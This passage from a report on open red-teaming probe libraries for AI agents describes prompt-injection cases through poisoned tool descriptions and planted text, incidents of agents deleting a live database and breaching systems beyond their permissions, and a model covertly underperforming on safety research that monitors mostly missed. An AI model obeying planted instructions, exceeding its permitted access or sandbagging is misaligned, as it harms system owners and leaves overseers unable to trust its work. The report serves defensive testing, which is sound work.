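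| Promptfoo | 0.115.0 on June 12, 2025 and 0.120.12 on January 12, 2026, with many others between them | Plugins for poisoned memory and for connected tools, by June 2025 |

garak and PyRIT have since reached versions 0.18.0 and 1.2.1. If a library's releases are three months apart, a probe finished at a random moment waits six weeks on average. This mostly affects people who install the packaged version, because NVIDIA also lets users install garak's development version straight from GitHub.

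It is hard to say when PyRIT first covered a given attack, because it is more of a toolkit than a catalogue. An expert could have used it to try a new attack the day the attack was published, but a less experienced user would have needed to know that the attack existed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) tested how well PyRIT handled threats to agents and analysed the gaps.

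New releases can also create work for contributors. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Valuta*, PyRIT 1.0.0 renamed central concepts and dropped its old interfaces, so people had to rewrite scripts made for earlier versions. The same release added techniques copied from garak. Copying spreads a good probe to more users but doesn't cover failures that both libraries have missed.

garak's agent probe was a real advance, though a narrow one. As garak describes it, the user can list the agent's tools or let the probe ask the agent what tools it has. The probe then makes up to five attempts per tool by default, each in a new conversation, and learns from the failures. If the agent forgets to mention a tool, the probe won't attack it. It also tests only what happens when somebody attacks the agent, so it wouldn't catch most accidents.

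### Six failures and the probes that followed

The following cases include two kinds of attack and four failures that involved no attacker. They are not a random sample, so their average delay would mean little.

| Failure | First event | Public disclosure | How it came to light | First matching probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in tool descriptions | No known victim | April 1, 2025 | Researchers' experiments | Promptfoo, probably by June 12, 2025 |
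| CurXecute, in which planted text could make the coding agent Cursor run an attacker's commands | No known victim | August 2025 | Security researchers | None found |
| A Replit agent deleted a live database | July 2025 | July 2025 | The user reported it | None found |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June 2026 | By November 2026 | The government learned of it in September | None found |
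| Claude models entered real systems during tests | Before the disclosures; exact dates unclear | July 30 to September 9, 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it | None found |
| GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research | Unclear | November 4, 2026 | Staff saw odd behaviour, then OpenAI ran matched tests | None found |

"None found" means that no probe targeting the specific failure was found in garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo. One may still exist under an unhelpful name, or a general probe may trigger the failure by chance. By December 5, 2026, library authors had had more than 16 months to write a probe for the Replit failure but only 31 days for the GPT-6 Astra failure, so a missing probe is much more worrying in the Replit case.

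The attack through tool descriptions is the only case with a likely match. It exploits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The agent reads each tool's full description, while the user usually sees a simplified version. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that instructions hidden in a description could make Cursor hand over private files, or send emails to an attacker instead of the recipient the user named.

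Promptfoo released an MCP plugin before June 12, so the delay was at most 72 days. DagsHub's *redteam-mcp (Red Team Model Context Protocol)*, a copy of the project's files, suggests that the plugin dates from May. Faizan Minhas, who also publishes Promptfoo's releases, wrote the plugin, so the quick response came from the project's regular team, not a volunteer. But it isn't clear that the first version tested poisoned descriptions. Promptfoo now lists instructions hidden in tool names or descriptions among the plugin's attacks, and its *MCP Security Testing Guide* includes a scenario with several tool servers, some malicious.

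The attack had already changed by then. On May 30, 59 days after the first disclosure, *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025) showed that attackers could use a tool's whole formal definition, not just its description, so a probe that exactly copied the April attack would have been out of date. garak's agent probe, which arrived about 13 months after the first disclosure, doesn't cover this failure either, because it attacks agents through conversation.

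Derczynski, a garak maintainer, asked for a CurXecute probe around the time of the disclosure, and the request was still open 14 days later. Two weeks is a reasonable time to build a test that needs a connected service, a settings file and a safe place to run commands. But even a maintainer who hears about a failure almost immediately may not have time to write the probe.

### The wait before disclosure

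When an agent fails inside a company, much of the delay comes before volunteers can start work on a probe. An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

A volunteer who could write a perfect probe in an afternoon would still have been about three months late. If writing the probe had taken 72 days, the most Promptfoo's MCP plugin could have taken, the total delay would have been more than five months. Halving that writing time would have saved only 36 days.

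Other cases may have involved similar waits. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Some delay is justified if a company needs time to work out what happened or help a system's owner repair it. Meanwhile, the company could share a simplified version of the failure with library maintainers, much as OSS-Fuzz tells a project's developers about a bug before the public. None of the three libraries seems to have a standing arrangement for this.

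Anthropic described its four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). While testing Claude models' ability to attack computer systems, the company had told them that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

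This failure seems to recur across companies. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google had confirmed a similar failure. Each new disclosure made a general probe more worthwhile, but somebody could probably have started writing one after the first.

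The failure in GPT-6 Astra was harder to notice because it left no damaged system behind. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research into making AI more capable. OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour. An outsider with ordinary access might have blamed a few bad results on difficult tasks.

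### What the missing probes would need

A probe for poisoned tool descriptions is the easiest of the six to build. The tester connects the agent to an honest test server and a malicious one, then asks it to send an ordinary email. The oracle checks the recipient in the tool call, because in Invariant Labs' experiment the agent never mentioned the changed address in the conversation. Invariant Labs also describes a version in which the attacker changes the description after the user has approved the tool. Testing that version requires one stage before the change and one after.

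For CurXecute, the tester would plant text in a service the agent can read, then check whether the agent has changed its settings or started a program. The test needs an isolated machine because a successful test runs a command.

A probe for the Replit failure needs a long task and no attacker. A tester could give the agent a disposable database, a half-finished repair and a clear instruction not to change anything, then compare the database before and after. But the failure may be very rare. If it happens in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs nearly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At four hours per run, that is about 12,000 hours of agent time. Volunteers can make the failure more likely by starting the agent just before the dangerous decision, but they may then miss how a long task leads the agent to that point.

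A probe based on the Medicare breach would need a realistic copy of a data portal, a legitimate task and a boundary that gets in the way of the task. The oracle would check whether the agent had gone past the boundary without permission. A news report that an agent breached a portal is enough to suggest this type of probe, but to reproduce the particular failure, the probe's author would also need to know what OpenAI's agent had been asked to do, what access it had and how it got in.

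A safe probe based on the incidents at Anthropic would use a closed network with convincing copies of outside systems, and would tell the agent that everything was a simulation. Because this would be true, an agent that ignored signs of a real system would reach the right conclusion, even though the same reasoning caused harm at Anthropic. The oracle's verdict should therefore be based on the agent's actions rather than its beliefs. It could check whether the agent attacked anything outside a written list of permitted targets, or whether it stopped to ask when the evidence conflicted with its instructions. The tester also has to check the network very carefully, because the same kind of misconfiguration would cause another incident.

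A single output from GPT-6 Astra isn't enough to reveal the failure, because the model left about 84% of the items unfinished even when it had no apparent reason to hold back. A probe has to compare two large groups of matched tasks that differ only in stated purpose. At the rates OpenAI reported, a tester would need about 490 independent items in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the number needed is higher, though comparing matched pairs may lower it somewhat.

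The tester would also have to separate hidden poor work from open refusal. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts and said that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. A probe that counted only completed items would score an open refusal the same as hidden poor work. Running the probe on an older model helps check whether the safety tasks are just harder. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so they probably were not.

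A library built around single prompts can't easily store most of these tests, especially those scored by comparing groups of runs. Contributors may find it easier to add such tests to Inspect, an open framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that can run agents in isolated environments with real files and programs.

### Open tools for unprompted misbehaviour

Some open tools look for bad behaviour that no attacker has asked for. Anthropic released the best-known one, Petri, in October 2025. It works as follows:

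1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. For example, an agent might discover during routine office work that its employer is hiding something.
2. An auditor, which is another AI model, turns this into a scenario. It plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls.
3. The agent being tested responds over many turns. The auditor can go back and try a different continuation.
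4. A third model reads the transcripts and scores them for traits such as deception.
5. The researcher reads the most worrying ones.

The first version came with 111 starting descriptions, and Anthropic tried them on 14 models. A second version, released in January 2026, added 70 more descriptions and measures to make the scenarios look less like tests.

Petri greatly reduces the work for a volunteer, who can contribute a paragraph instead of a complete application. Someone could have turned the Medicare breach into a Petri scenario within hours of reading about it. The judge also receives the agent's tool calls, so it can detect an attempt to delete a database even if the agent reports no problems in its final message.

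Petri's tests are less realistic than tests with real tools because the auditor invents the tools' responses, which may become inconsistent over a long task. There is no real database to inspect afterwards, so a model judges the outcome from the transcript. In Anthropic's first tests, some models tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as putting sugar in sweets. A researcher then has to decide whether this behaviour is a dangerous tendency or an artefact of a strange scenario. Petri is also poorly suited to a failure like GPT-6 Astra's, because measuring the quality of research work requires real tasks with reliable grading.

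Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, starts from one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it appears. A researcher might use Petri to find a suspicious behaviour and Bloom to estimate its frequency. Somebody still has to think of the situation or behaviour to test, though Petri's open-ended conversations are more likely to reveal something unexpected. Both tools and most of their built-in scenarios also come from a company that makes AI models, so they don't solve the problem of ownership.

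### Failures missing from the dates

These six failures are unusual because they all became public. We can't date failures that nobody noticed, and companies may never publish some of the ones they notice. A failure that damages a government portal is more likely to come out than one that makes an agent's research slightly worse, even if the research failures are more common. Any table like this also makes companies that disclose their incidents look worse than companies that don't.

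Counting only failures that are already public makes disclosure delays look shorter than they are. Suppose new agent failures appear at a steady rate over 24 months, and half take three months to become public and half take 18. At the end of the period, the public knows about the quickly disclosed failures from the first 21 months but the slowly disclosed ones from only the first six. The average delay among the known failures is 6.3 months, but the true average is 10.5.

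The same problem affects comparisons between libraries. A library could add a probe within a week of every disclosure and still miss most failures if most hadn't been disclosed. To estimate how many go undisclosed, someone would need to examine a random sample of ordinary agent runs by hand, including those that seemed to go well. Companies have the records to do this, but volunteers would need users to donate their records, and those of an agent that reads email or patient files are hard to share safely.

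## How a community library should admit, rank, renew and retire probes

Maintainers can decide how to handle submitted probes, though they can't make companies disclose failures sooner. The policy below borrows from two open projects and from the records of fuzzing, bug bounties and competitions, but nobody has tried it as a whole. Some of its rules follow from findings. Others, including most of the exact numbers, are matters of judgement and are marked "judgement".

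### What garak and Inspect Evals ask of contributors

garak accepts probes in much the same way as other open-source projects accept code. A contributor copies the program, adds a probe with its own tests, and proposes the change. According to garak's contribution guide, all tests must pass and each change needs a sign-off from its author. The maintainers review almost every proposal, usually in conversation with the contributor. The project covers security, so a probe for biased or offensive text would mostly be out of scope. It also favours discovery over benchmarking and accepts that its tests will keep changing, which suits a library meant to catch new failures.

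Passing the tests doesn't show that a probe works. garak suggests trying a new probe during development on a blank stand-in for the model, with a detector that passes everything. This quickly shows whether the code runs, but not whether the attack would succeed against a real agent.

Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the Inspect framework, started with a similar approach, which didn't scale. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the project when it had just over 70 evaluations. Volunteers joined five-week groups in which one technical manager supervised five to ten engineers. Before coding, each volunteer wrote a plan for the manager and another volunteer to review.

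By the time the collection had passed 120 evaluations, this was too much work. On May 8, 2026, the project stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that thorough checks on every submission created unreasonable friction. Contributors now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one fixed version. Inspect Evals then checks each new entry:

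- A program confirms that the file has the right format, that the repository is public, and that no existing evaluation has the same name.
- An AI reviewer, Claude, checks that the code defines the promised test, fits its description, and contains nothing dangerous, such as an attempt to steal passwords.
- The AI reviewer also warns about similar names and titles, but these warnings don't block the entry.
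- A contributor can appeal, and a maintainer can overrule the AI reviewer.

The rules for changing existing code have tightened further. According to Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on November 23, only contributors approved in advance may propose code changes. Anyone else who finds a fault should report it and upload logs that show it. AI has made fixes easy to write, so the logs are probably more useful to the maintainers than a stranger's code.

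None of the listed checks runs the evaluation on a model, so an entry in the register could have a broken detector. The duplicate checks compare names, so they can easily miss two probes for the same failure that have different names.

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* also prefers evaluations that researchers already cite and that come from well-known organisations. That preference makes sense for benchmarks, and the register doesn't enforce it. A probe library shouldn't make it an entry requirement, because a failure that somebody noticed last week has no citations. The library should judge the evidence in the logs and ignore the contributor's reputation.

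There is weak evidence that outside contributions can lower a collection's quality. The Agent Security Harness, an open set of agent tests, had a lower self-assessed score after adding community plugins, but stricter grading could also explain the drop.

### From submission to admission

A library could keep two lists. The provisional list would contain every probe that has passed the automatic checks, each clearly labelled as unreviewed by a person. The core list would contain reviewed probes, and only these would count towards published scores. Someone who urgently needs a test for a new failure could then get one within a day, without making the whole library less trustworthy. This proposal is a judgement, though the history of Inspect Evals suggests that a single standard ends up either too slow or too weak.

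Before building a test application, contributors should send a half-page plan describing the failure mode, how it comes about, and which record would prove it. Writing the plan takes much less time than building the application, and a maintainer may be able to see from the plan that the probe is a duplicate.

The full submission should include the application, its starting state, the agent's permissions and the oracle. A program can then do most of the checking:

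1. It builds the application from scratch, resets it, and confirms that the starting state is the same both times.
2. It gives the agent the ordinary task without the attack or the awkward condition. An agent that can't do the task at all would look safe for the wrong reason.
3. It runs the oracle on a few cases with known answers.
4. It runs the probe repeatedly and records how often the failure occurs.
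5. It compares the result with the failures already in the library.

The second step addresses a problem that Abbas and colleagues encountered in agent evaluations. Agents sometimes completed none of the tasks, and contributors then had to read the logs to rule out an obvious fault in the setup.

For the third step, the author of the invoice probe might supply five cases:

| What the agent did | Correct verdict |
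|---|---|
| Paid the attacker with the usual payment tool | Failure |
| Set up a standing order to the attacker | Failure |
| Chose the attacker as payee, but the confirmation step stopped the payment | No failure, if the probe tests for lost money |
| Refused and quoted the planted note | No failure |
| Returned an empty response | Invalid run |

Researchers have found real detectors counting quoted refusals as successful attacks and empty responses as good behaviour, so these cases are worth the effort. The second case checks that the oracle detects the harm itself, not just one particular way of causing it.

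In the fourth step, the contributor's claimed failure rate can determine the number of runs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes five runs if the claimed rate is 50%, and 59 if it is 5%. Contributors gain nothing by exaggerating, because a probe with an inflated rate gets fewer runs and is more likely to be rejected. This rule can also admit probes for rare failures, which OpenAI's 50% threshold excludes.

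A probe's published success rate should come only from the library's own runs. A contributor who tries an attack until it works and then stops will overestimate its success rate, even without meaning to.

Inspect Evals used a stricter test of reproducibility, at least while it accepted code. Contributors ran a new version of a benchmark on part of its data and investigated any result that differed from the published one by more than 5%. This threshold would work badly for a single probe. If an agent fails one time in five, 20 runs have only a 60% chance of giving a rate within five percentage points of the truth. A five-point margin of error would take about 250 runs. It is better to publish the number of failures and runs with the uncertainty in the rate. For example, four failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from 6% to 44%.

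Someone has to pay to run the probes. Abbas and colleagues let contributors stop at $100 or 10–20% of a benchmark's data, but acknowledge that this can miss rare but important cases. A library could set a similar limit and keep expensive probes on the provisional list until someone donates the remaining runs (judgement).

A person should still read each probe before it enters the core library. Strong evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that are easy for people. The benchmark had 251 groups of questions that had made AI models fail and that at least three out of four people could solve, but a further audit removed 115 groups (46%) for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. An agent can similarly "fail" a probe because the task was unclear.

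### Why one run per probe misleads

*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how much a single try can hide. The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family consists of four closely related versions of one question. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models and calculated, among other scores, the chance of k correct answers in a row:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

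where c is the number of correct answers in n runs. If c counts safe runs, this is simply one minus garak's hit@k. An agent that is safe in five runs out of six scores 83% for one run but only 33% for four, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs avoid the failure.

Their strictest score requires four correct answers to each of the four versions, or 16 in total. It separates models that look similar on a single try:

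| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last of these models differ by less than seven percentage points on a single try but by more than 29 on the strict score. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Repeating the same question, or asking each version once, would therefore reveal only part of the problem.

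These were single questions with no tools and no attacker, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fail. The same arithmetic applies to agents, though. An agent that resists an attack 98% of the time has a 72% chance of resisting all of 16 independent attempts. A library should therefore publish both the average failure rate and the share of failure groups in which the agent never failed.

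### Counting by failure, keeping variety

The competitions showed that thousands of successful attacks may be rewordings of a few ideas. A library should therefore group submissions by failure mode and by the route that leads to it. For an attack, the route might be an email, a tool description or the agent's long-term memory. For an accident, it might be a half-finished job or excessive permissions. "Unauthorised payment through a planted document" would be one group, however the document is worded.

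A payment diverted through a poisoned memory would belong to a different group. Filtering documents wouldn't stop it, so it also counts as new under Li and colleagues' definition, which covers failures that existing fixes wouldn't have prevented. The hard cases fall in between, such as a note in a spreadsheet instead of an invoice. Two maintainers should decide these and record their reasons (judgement).

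A library should keep more than one probe per group. For each of the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, 61% to 85% of the families that caused any failure did so through only one of their four versions. Keeping one version at random would have missed the failure in three quarters of those families, on average. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

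The library should therefore not count each new wording as a new failure, but it should keep several examples in each group because wording matters. Four or five per group seems reasonable (judgement). The maintainers should choose examples that differ in setting and wording, and include at least one that works on a robust agent, since such attacks tend to work on other agents too. The remaining submissions can stay in an archive. The library should also record how many contributors found each failure independently, because the discovery estimates depend on that number.

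### Ranking the probes

Few users have time to run every probe, so garak sorts its probes into tiers. Tier 1 is for probes where a low pass rate may be a problem in itself, and tier 2 is for those where the main concern is scoring worse than other systems. The importance of a tier 3 probe depends on how people use the system. Tier 9 contains duplicated, outdated, fluctuating and non-adversarial probes, which users can mostly ignore.

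These definitions would put most accident probes in tier 9, because nobody is attacking the agent. A coding agent that deletes a live database would also count as "fluctuating" if it did so only occasionally. Yet garak's documentation defines security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its data, and deleting a database damages at least two of these. The same page discusses a version of the tiers centred on harm to the whole system, in which an accident probe like this could rank much higher. A library for agents should use tiers closer to that version.

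A numerical score makes the trade-offs easier to see. Suppose reviewers rate each probe from 0 to 10 on five things:

- Severity is the harm if the failure happens in real use.
- Exposure is how many agents in use have the tools and permissions that the failure requires.
- Novelty is high if the library has few probes for this failure or route.
- Transfer is the share of a fixed panel of agents on which the probe works.
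- Cost covers the money and time needed to run the probe.

The score is then

score = a × severity + b × exposure + c × novelty + d × transfer − e × cost

where the letters a to e are weights. Three invented probes might receive these ratings:

| Probe | Severity | Exposure | Novelty | Transfer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice: a planted note changes the payee | 8 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Memory: text saved in one task diverts a later one | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
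| Database: an agent deletes live data during a long repair | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

Each of three plausible sets of weights puts a different probe first:

| Weights | Invoice | Memory | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | **25** | 20 | 16 |
| Novelty counts three times | 29 | **38** | 28 |
| Severity counts three times, cost is ignored | 43 | 39 | **45** |

Equal weights might suit a developer who runs a quick scan every day. Extra weight on novelty would help maintainers decide which unfinished probe to complete next. The last set of weights would suit a company that is about to give an agent access to important systems and shouldn't skip a test because it is expensive.

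Small disagreements can also change the ranking. If one reviewer rates the database probe's severity as 9 instead of 10, its score under the last set of weights drops to 42 and the invoice probe takes first place. Adding the ratings is also a judgement, and a flawed one, because a probe for a terrible harm that no agent in use could cause would still score well on severity. The library should therefore publish all five ratings, let users choose the weights, and treat scores within a few points as ties.

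### One month's work

Suppose a library receives 300 submissions in a month, and a maintainer needs 20 minutes to judge one. Reading them all would take 100 hours. If automatic checks reject 180 of them and the remaining 120 fall into 60 groups, reading one representative per group takes 20 hours. The number of hours is

hours = submissions × share that pass the checks × groups per passing submission × minutes each / 60

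All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Change to the assumptions | Items to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 |
| The checks let through 240 submissions instead of 120 | 120 | 40 |
| The 120 submissions contain no duplicates | 120 | 40 |
| Each item takes an hour | 60 | 60 |
| All three of the above | 240 | 240 |
| A new attack brings in 1,200 submissions | 240 | 80 |

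The checks could realistically let through 240 submissions. When AI tools improved, the reports curl received became much better, and its maintainers had more work. The checks save time by removing broken submissions, so they save less time as contributors' tools get better at producing working ones.

Twenty hours is also too low because maintainers have to check the automation. Spending three minutes to confirm each of the 60 duplicates adds three hours, and reading a random tenth of the rejected submissions adds six more, which brings the total to 29. The sample is worth reading because, if the checks had wrongly rejected 15 good probes, it would have about an 80% chance of including at least one.

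Upkeep could soon take more time than reading submissions. If the library admits 30 probes a month and each needs two hours of repairs a year, repairs take 20 hours a month after four months and 60 hours a month after a year. Inspect Evals moved evaluation code to the authors' own repositories partly because keeping so many evaluations working together had become impractical. That leaves repairs to the authors, and one who loses interest may leave a probe broken. A library could offer abandoned probes to new volunteers and move them out of the core library if nobody takes them within three months (judgement).

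### When to rerun, repair and retire

Most of the bugs OSS-Fuzz reported came from recent code changes, so a library should rerun its probes whenever an agent gets a new model, tool or set of permissions. Also rerunning them every few months would catch changes that nobody announced (judgement).

A first pass can be quick. Running 360 probes five times each takes 1,800 runs. At two minutes per run, that is 60 hours of agent time, which ten machines could finish in six hours. Five runs can easily miss an intermittent failure, so probes for the most severe failures should get more.

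To find out whether a new version of an agent is worse, maintainers should compare the two versions probe by probe, which is one of the methods that Abbas and colleagues recommend for comparing models. The standard error of the average difference is

SE = SD / √N

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of probes. Suppose the old version failed 20 of 100 probes. The new one fails 28, because it has fixed one old failure and added nine. Compared probe by probe, the increase is eight percentage points, give or take six, so the new version is probably worse. If the maintainers treated the two sets of results as unrelated, the margin would be about 12 points and they might dismiss the change as noise.

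Each run should be recorded as a failure, a pass or invalid. A run counts as a pass only if the agent's records show that the agent reached the planted text or the dangerous decision. This rule catches probes that no longer reach the agent. Maintainers should also check each probe by running it on an old, weak agent known to fail it.

The detectors also need testing. garak compares its detectors' verdicts on replies with labels from both people and models. It rates an F1 score above 0.8 as excellent and one of 0.2 or below as critical, and it calculates a margin of error only if there are at least 50 replies. A library could adopt these rules and also label some fresh replies whenever a major new model comes out.

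If a repair could change a probe's results, the probe should get a new version number, as Inspect Evals requires for its evaluations. Otherwise a repaired detector could make agents seem safer or more dangerous when the agents haven't changed.

A probe that no longer makes current agents fail should move to a regression set, which maintainers rerun to check that fixed flaws haven't returned. The condition might be no failures in 59 runs on each agent in the panel, split between the stored probe and new variants of it. That would give 95% confidence that an agent's average failure rate across those runs is below 5%. Maintainers should still keep the probe, because an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 30% chance of passing all 59 runs. If an agent fails a probe in the regression set, the probe should return to the active list after a second confirmed failure.

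Deleting a probe makes sense only if it duplicates others, tests a tool that no longer exists, or has an oracle that nobody can repair. Even then, the library should keep a short record of the failure the probe tested for, so a later contributor can rebuild the test.

### How other living benchmarks stay current

Tests of AI models' abilities also go out of date. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes how researchers' methods have changed. Early benchmarks kept the answers hidden on a central server. When models began training on much of the web, researchers looked for copied test questions after the fact, for example by searching for overlapping strings of words. Newer benchmarks try to stay ahead by adding material that no model could have seen.

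Four approaches show what a probe library could borrow:

| Benchmark | Published approach | Difficulty for a probe library |
|---|---|---|
| Dynabench | People keep adding examples that current models get wrong | It needs a steady supply of skilled attackers |
| RealTimeQA | Questions draw on events after a model's training data ends | A new incident may repeat an old failure |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | 112 questions are public and 432 are hidden | Outsiders can't check the hidden part |
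| *IdeaTaste* | Models see research up to 2025, and the score depends on papers from 2026 | Companies may not disclose later incidents |

*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely research proposals written by models match what researchers later published. A similar test would work well for a probe library. The maintainers could freeze the library on January 1 and count how many of the failures disclosed over the following year its probes could have triggered. Unlike a count of new probes, this would measure whether the library had kept pace, though it would still miss failures that nobody disclosed.

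Kelly and colleagues say that tests like theirs need continual renewal, possibly through open contributions, but they don't set a schedule. A library should set one, because maintainers busy with new submissions will tend to put off replacing old probes. Replacing a tenth of the scored probes every month would renew most of the set within a year (judgement).

### Open probes and hidden ones

Publishing everything lets strangers find broken detectors, contributors see whether a failure is already covered, and small companies test their agents without asking permission. A user who receives a bad score can also check whether the test was fair. Outsiders can't check a hidden test, so a mistake in it may last for years.

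Developers can train on public probes, deliberately or by accident, so a fully open library may end up measuring how well agents have learned its contents. Attackers can also use the probes that still make agents fail.

Hidden tests have practical problems too. Abbas and colleagues found that owners of private test sets restrict access in different ways, which made it hard for Inspect Evals to obtain results on them. There was no standard procedure when they wrote, and they call for a central, trusted one. Testing a model that runs on a company's servers also requires sending the probe to that company, which could keep a copy, so a hidden probe has a limited life even if its keepers never leak it.

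*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that a small public part of a benchmark can be useful. Kelly and colleagues chose about a fifth of the questions by type, difficulty, and how well each one separated strong models from weak ones. Models ranked almost exactly the same on this public part as on the whole benchmark, with a correlation of 0.97. They measured this before the questions were public, so the correlation may fall if developers train on them.

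A library can detect training on its probes by watching for a growing difference between an agent's failure rates on public and hidden probes. Suppose an agent fails five of 100 public probes and 15 of 100 hidden ones of the same kinds and difficulty. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the developer has probably trained the agent on the public probes.

The best compromise is to publish some parts of a probe and withhold others. The library should publish the application, the oracle and a description of the failure, since these take the most work to build and are of little use to an attacker. It can withhold some variants and the exact text of attacks that still work on widely used agents. After a fixed period, perhaps six months, it should publish the hidden variants and replace them (judgement). It could keep an attack private for longer if releasing it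 would still cause serious harm, deciding again at each deadline. These deadlines would avoid the open-ended secrecy of the competition on planted instructions.

Accident probes can be public from the start because they contain no hostile text to copy. Developers could still train on them, so the library should keep some variants hidden. At least two independent organisations should hold these variants. If the only holder sells agents or security products, other companies will have good reason to distrust the scores.

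### How much of this work AI can do

AI can already generate more probes than people can read, and it is good at producing variants of a known attack. It may be worse at choosing a direction nobody has tried. In *IdeaTaste*, which covers more than 90,000 proposals by six models, the models could adopt a research community's tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches it later pursued. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below real papers, with the largest gap on expected success. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst.

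A probe is easier to check than a research proposal because anyone can run it and see whether it works. A strange idea for a probe does little harm if a machine can reject it within minutes. The finding about research proposals is therefore a better argument against letting a model decide which gaps the library should fill than against letting it write probes.

Checking is a more promising job for AI. Inspect Evals uses agents to examine records of agents' runs, repair failing tests and review the whole collection for a particular kind of fault. Its *Evaluation Checklist* also assigns some checks to agents. The project still requires people to review and test AI-written code before submitting it, and asks them to answer human reviewers' comments in their own words. It hasn't published how often its AI reviewer makes mistakes, so we don't know how much of the agents' work maintainers could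 safely stop checking.

Two AI reviewers can agree on the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove them right. Kelly and colleagues had two models from different companies explain why answers were wrong, and the models chose the same cause in 84% of cases, but people only spot-checked the explanations. It still makes sense to use a reviewer from a different company than the agent under test, since a model may be lenient towards its own family.

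Unlike most projects, a probe library receives submissions full of text designed to divert AI agents, and an AI reviewer has to read it. The reviewer should therefore have no passwords, no internet access and no power to admit a probe. It should only be able to run the checks in an isolated environment and write a report.

AI has its weakest record in deciding which failures matter most. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference and tested whether models could pick the better one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even the best result might be partly due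 to luck.

Baig and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Doing well at other work therefore doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the people seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time. Ranking probes may also be easier than ranking research proposals, because some ratings, such as transfer and cost, are measured. Severity, exposure and novelty still require judgement, which people should supply for now.

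People aren't very reliable judges either. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%. It rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after talking, and reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues also excluded pairs with similar scores. For its most important decisions, a library should copy this procedure by having two reviewers rate a probe separately, discuss any large difference, and rate it again. Doing this for all 60 groups in the example would at least double the 20 hours of reading, so the library should reserve it for probes whose rank depends on the disputed rating (judgement).

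Maintainers can test how reliable an AI reviewer is by occasionally giving it submissions with known faults, such as an oracle that counts an empty response as a pass. If it misses four out of 20, they should expect it to miss a substantial share of similar faults in real submissions. They should repeat the test whenever the reviewer's model changes. GPT-6 Astra did worse work when OpenAI described a task as safety research, and a reviewer with the same tendency could approve faulty probes while its reports looked normal.
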